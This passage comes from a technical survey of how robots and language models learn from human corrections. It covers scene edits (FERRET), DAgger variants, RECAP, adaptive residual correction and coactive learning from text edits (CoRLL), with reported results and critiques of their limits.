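A trace can be ambiguous in the same way as a push. Drawing the arm away from a laptop may also take it away from a cup beside the laptop and the edge of the table. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* introduces FERRET, a system in which the person edits the scene while the robot's motion stays fixed. If the person moves the laptop until the motion becomes acceptable, the improvement can't be due to the robot's path, speed or posture.

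The researchers compared the network from feature expansive reward learning with two new designs. The relational model describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, so moving the laptop left has the same effect as moving the gripper right. The graph model, which has two variants, learns the relations itself, including those between objects.

| Scenario | From moving the robot | From moving objects |
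|---|---|---|
| Avoid a laptop | All models learned it | Only the relational model learned much the same feature as before |
| Avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it | No model connected the feature to the laptop alone | The relational model came close, and the graph models avoided too wide an area |
| Avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup | The graph models had almost no error for a closed cup | Not tested |

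The second scenario is the best evidence for editing the scene, because moving the robot failed with every model. The third shows the value of describing objects by their attributes. The older network does not receive these attributes, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. But the traces in that scenario came from moving the robot, so the result doesn't show that scene edits can teach features that depend on attributes.

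The researchers made all the traces themselves and haven't yet run their planned user study, so we don't know whether people would think of moving the laptop, or would move it in ways that help the network learn. An edit can also be ambiguous, since moving the laptop changes its distance from the cup and the table edge too. Some real objects, such as a stove, are impractical to move, but the researchers collect traces in extended reality, where a person can move virtual objects, swap a full cup for an empty one, and put a virtual arm in dangerous places without damaging anything. They tested only whether FERRET learned the feature, and leave finding its weight from edits to future work.

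### Saying which feature was meant

A person could also explain the correction in words. Saying "Not so close to the stove" identifies the object immediately, without moving anything. Torne and colleagues already use language in a related way when they ask people to name the qualities they use to compare trajectories.

The words don't show how quickly the danger falls with distance, or how much longer a path the person would accept to avoid it. A trace can supply the rate, and corrections can supply the trade-off. Some explanations are also too vague to measure. "Be careful" could mean moving slowly, holding the cup low or staying away from the stove.

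Language may be most useful for choosing between the explanations for conflicting feedback. If the robot asks whether the person has changed their mind or objects to something in this kitchen, one answer could replace the ten alternating corrections. The robot would still need to check that answer against later corrections, because people don't always know why they pushed the robot.

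## Correcting learned policies and written text

A robot can learn a missing feature only if it has a list of features and a planner that uses them. Many current robots have neither and instead run a policy, a neural network that maps camera images directly to movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), developers build one kind of policy, the vision-language-action model, by taking a network trained on internet images and text and training it further to output actions, usually a short chunk at a time.

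If someone pushes such a robot from A to B in the laptop scene, the robot has no weight on exposure that it could increase, so the designer has to choose what the push should change. The robot can copy the person's movements, which assumes those movements were correct. It can learn only that they were better than its own. Or it can use them to limit where and how its policy may change, and let a reward for finishing the task determine the rest.

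### Copying the person's action

A policy trained only on good demonstrations has no examples of the situations its own mistakes lead to. Dataset aggregation (DAgger) collects such examples.

1. Run the policy while a person watches.
2. Record the person's actions in the states the robot reaches.
3. Add these examples to the training data and retrain the policy to reproduce them.
4. Repeat with the new policy.

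Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, distinguish the original DAgger, in which an expert is always available to label the robot's states with actions, from HG-DAgger, in which a person takes over only when they think it necessary. *ESI* (2026) describes another variant, Sirius, which learns from both the robot's actions and the person's but weights them differently.

If a person gives up correcting the robot at B, the robot learns to take B, as in maximum-margin planning. The correction also doesn't include the reason B was better, so the policy has to infer from the images when to do the same again.

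A policy trained to copy corrections may generalize poorly when it has only a few. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) retrained a vision-language-action model on five to eight corrections for each of three simulated kitchen tasks. Success improved by 40% when the robot started exactly where it had received the corrections, but the improvement did not carry over to new object positions or kitchens. Five to eight corrections is a hard test for copying, which can need tens to hundreds of interactions.

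### Comparing actions and predicting success

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes APO, a method that treats an intervention as a preference for the person's action over the robot's. This assumes less than copying the person does, because the person's action only has to be better than the robot's. But whether an action is good also depends on what follows it. A person may lift the cup because they plan to go around the laptop next. If the robot copies the lift and then continues over the laptop, the spill could be worse.

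A value function can account for later events because it predicts how well the rest of the task will go. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* trains one on comparisons. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained one on whether each attempt succeeded, rather than on human preferences, for a vision-language-action model that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes.

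In the RECAP method, people first label each attempt as a success or a failure. A value function then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. An action's advantage is the number of steps it saves. If the function predicts 100 remaining steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80, the robot has saved 100 − 80 − 10 = 10 steps.

The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with an extra text input indicating whether each action's advantage was above a threshold. When the robot works on its own, this input is always set to "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that had a high advantage in training.

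RECAP marks every corrective action as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but they acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and that taking over disrupts the robot. They use corrections to fix large mistakes, and improve details such as speed using the robot's own attempts. By contrast, Hi-ORS, which *Vision-Language-Action Safety* also describes, keeps a corrected episode only if it passes a reward-based filter.

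In the laptop scene, RECAP's value function would favour A, the shortest path, unless the person labelling the attempts counted passing over the laptop as a failure. The preference for avoiding the laptop would have to come from those labels, because marking a correction as positive does not change the value function.

RECAP more than doubled successful tasks per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. How much the corrections contributed is unclear. In a test that required a T-shirt's collar to face up, the robot reached 97% success without any corrections. For box assembly, each round combined 600 unassisted attempts with 360 corrected ones, and the experiment had no version without the corrected attempts.

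### Correcting only when and where the person did

Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, use corrections without treating them as actions to copy. Their method, adaptive residual correction, leaves the original policy unchanged and adds a small adjustment called a residual:

action = policy's action + gate × residual

The gate is 0 or 1, and when it is 0 the robot behaves exactly as before. For each task, a person watched about 8 to 10 attempts and nudged the arm with a handheld controller when it needed help.

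The timing of these nudges trains the gate, which learns to recognize the five states just before each correction. Its training excludes states during a correction, because the person has already changed them and the robot won't encounter them when it works alone. In ten unassisted runs, a gate trained on states during corrections never opened, while the one trained on earlier states opened in every run. But on the marker task, the gate trained on earlier states recognized only 17 of 36 corrections that it had not trained on.

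The robot also uses the nudges to choose which movements to try. Suppose an arm has two joints, and three corrections turn them by (2, 1), (4, 2) and (0.4, −0.8) degrees. Their squared sizes are 5, 20 and 0.8. The direction (2, 1) accounts for 25 of the total 25.8, or 97%, so the robot would keep that direction and discard the other. On the real seven-jointed arm, two or three directions accounted for 96% to 98% of the total, depending on the task. Large corrections dominate this calculation, so the robot could discard the direction of a small but important correction.

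The robot then practises alone for two rounds. In each run, it shifts its actions along one of the kept directions whenever the gate is open and receives a reward based on how the task went. A reinforcement-learning algorithm uses these rewards to learn the residual, with a penalty on large adjustments. The training data does not include the person's actions.

A correction can therefore help even if it is too large or too small. If someone stops at B, the robot learns when to adjust and in which direction, and the reward determines how far. But the reward has to include what the person cares about, because a robot rewarded only for delivering the cup has no reason to leave A.

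Singh and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid robot, with 12 trials per task. They compared it with a network that predicted the person's corrections directly and applied them through the same gate.

| Task | Original policy | Copying the corrections | Adaptive residual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7/12 | 3/12 | 12/12 |
| Putting a marker in a groove | 3/12 | 5/12 | 7/12 |
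| Stacking cups | 2/12 | 3/12 | 8/12 |

Across all three tasks, adaptive residual correction succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the original policy and 31% for copying. Its advantage over copying is clear for trays (p = 0.0003 by Fisher's exact test), uncertain for cups (p = 0.10), and could easily be due to chance for the marker (p = 0.68). Copying did worse than the original policy on trays, but this could also be due to chance (p = 0.21).

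These results don't show why the method performed better, because the copying network could move all seven joints freely and had no practice runs. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a matched version that copied the corrections within the same few directions and size limits as the method. Comparing the two isolates the effect of learning from reward instead of imitating the person.

In 2,499 states where the gate was open, the median adjustment at the joint that moved most was 0.52° for copying and 0.14° for adaptive residual correction. Excluding trivial adjustments, the two versions moved the same way along the main direction only 38% of the time.

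However, the researchers compared them only on recorded states. The matched version never ran on the robot, so it has no success rate, and we can't tell whether the reward made the difference. The penalty on large adjustments may also explain part of the difference in size. The matched version had barely learned to predict people's corrections, as training reduced its error on new ones only from 1.98° to 1.90°. Copying might do better with more corrections.

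### Following the person more closely where they are consistent

Zhao and colleagues also leave the original policy unchanged, but they limit the adjustment differently. A correction model looks at the action the policy proposes and predicts how a person would change it, along with how much such changes vary in each part of the action. The robot's action then has to satisfy

(1/D) Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ ε

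Here D is the number of values in the action chunk, aᵢ is the robot's i-th value, hᵢ is the predicted corrected value, σᵢ is the predicted spread, and ε is a fixed limit. Training enforces this limit approximately, through a penalty. A value function trained on task reward is used to favour actions that lead to success.

When people corrected a robot that was plugging in a phone charger, their corrections varied about three times as much in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. The same deviation therefore counts about nine times as much in the most consistent joint, so the robot follows the person closely in that joint and has more freedom in the others. An earlier method, SiLRI, also allows for unreliable corrections but sets a single limit for the whole action.

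The researchers tested this on three real tasks and one simulated one, starting with about 20 episodes of corrections per task. Average success was 91%, compared with 39% for the original policy and 58% for RLT, a method that replaces the policy's proposal with the person's action in its training data. The largest gain was in hanging up snack packets, from 0% to 85%. Training the policy on raw corrections instead produced one of the two weakest variants on that task. For two of the real tasks, the scores cover only the final, precise stage.

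The method has the same weakness as the Kalman filter. If everyone stops at B, the spread is small, so the limit keeps the robot close to B.

### Writing a cost function from a few corrections

RECAP, adaptive residual correction and Zhao and colleagues' method all learn value functions from success or task reward. Unlike these methods, OopsieRecover infers a cost function from the correction itself, without a fixed list of features.

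The person corrects the robot and says why, for example that it should keep a mug upright when placing it on a plate. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, finds the relevant objects and writes a small program:

cost = gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost)

The gate limits the cost to situations where it matters, so tilting the mug might add to the cost only near the plate. λ sets the weight given to progress on the task.

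The system then checks the program against the recordings. The gated correction cost must be lower on average during the person's correction than just before it. This requirement is close to the assumption in coactive learning. A second check requires the cost before the correction to rise above a threshold at least once. But the threshold is the lowest cost in that period while the gate was open, so almost any program whose gate opens will pass, and the first check does most of the filtering.

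To use the program, the robot samples several action chunks from its vision-language-action model, predicts how each would move the objects, and carries out the one with the lowest cost. In effect, the robot has a planner again, but the planner can choose only among the sampled chunks. If they all pass over the laptop, the robot will pass over it even with the right cost function.

In a simulated task with a coffee mug, this approach reached 84% success after eight corrections. Copying reached 28%, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that took the same number of corrections or three times as many. The real-robot results are more informative, because the simulated robot used the simulator's own physics to predict each action's effect, which no real robot can do. With three to six corrections per task, the real robot completed 61% of the task stages on average, compared with 35% for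 the next-best method.

### Turning edits into preferences

A language model is also a policy without a separate planner, and people often correct its output. Someone who edits an email drafted by the model improves it, but the edited version may still be far from the best one. Coactive learning assumes this kind of feedback. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley et al., 2024) introduces CoRLL, an algorithm based on this assumption.

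1. Generate k drafts and show the person the one the model scores highest.
2. Let the person edit or accept it.
3. If they edit it, store the new version as preferred to the draft.
4. After collecting a batch of pairs, typically 64, take one step of direct preference optimization.

The update mainly affects the words that changed. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the log-probability of a text is a sum with one term per token. Suppose the draft is "Your refund is late because your bank is slow", and the person changes it to "Your refund is late and we are sorry". The terms for the first four words are the same in both versions and cancel, so the model learns only from the endings. If the edit is in the middle, the later words follow different text, so their terms no longer cancel exactly. Training can then change the probability of words the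 person didn't edit.

In their experiments, Tucker and colleagues simulated the human editor with an expert model trained for each task. In one version, the expert wrote five answers and returned the one with the smallest improvement over the draft. In another, it rewrote only the last 5 to 20 tokens. The learning model's reward rose in both cases.

They also compared CoRLL with ordinary preference learning, in which the expert chose between two answers from the model being trained. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model beat the original.

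| Feedback | Summaries, 7-billion-parameter model | Assistant answers, 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better answers from the expert | 67% | 59% |
| The same, with some worse answers included | 67% | 59% |
| Choices between the model's own answers | 56% | 54% |

Including worse answers had almost no effect, although late in training they made up more than 35% of the pairs for summaries and more than 45% for assistant answers. These mistakes were probably mild, because they occurred when none of the expert's five answers beat the draft and the expert returned the best of the five. A real person who misunderstands the topic could make much more harmful edits.

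The win rates are for complete replacement answers, so they don't measure how well learning from edits works. The expert's answers also gave the model examples of better writing, which it could not get from choices between its own answers. Real edits would also have that advantage if the person wrote better than the model. But the same expert supplied the feedback and the reward that measured progress, which makes the test easier than learning from a real person.

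### Where the linear theory stops

The coactive regret bound requires an exact optimum, which a language model can't find because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10³⁰⁰ possible texts of 64 tokens. CoRLL instead takes the best of k samples. In a small experiment with film reviews, three samples worked better than one, and nine worked little better than three. The two larger experiments used only one sample. If the model already scores the edited version above its draft, the update is smaller, as it is for a robot with an inexact planner.

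The bound also depends on fixed features and on the length of the true weight vector. A neural network changes its internal features as it learns, and no single weight vector describes what the person wants. Tucker and colleagues prove a more general result:

average regret ≤ (total slack + total loss of the preference learner) / (αT)

For the perceptron, the total loss is at most 2R‖w*‖√T, which gives the earlier bound. Tucker and colleagues do not expect a similar formula for deep networks. When the model shows its highest-scoring draft, the loss in each round is how much the person's edit improves that draft. The result therefore implies low regret if edits improve the drafts less and less and the slack is small, but it doesn't show that these conditions will hold.

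People may also stop editing before a draft is what they want, because edits reflect effort as well as preference. Suppose an email draft has a wrong date, which adds 2 to its regret, and a cold tone, which adds 3. Correcting the date takes a few seconds and rewriting the tone takes ten minutes, so the person corrects only the date. Once the model gets dates right, the person stops editing, although each draft still has a regret of 3. The bound never falls below this remaining regret, as with someone who stops correcting a robot at B.

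The stored pairs are still correct, because the email with the right date is better. But treating unedited drafts as approved would teach the model to keep the cold tone. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how strongly the person prefers the new version, since adding the word "not" may matter more than rewriting a paragraph.
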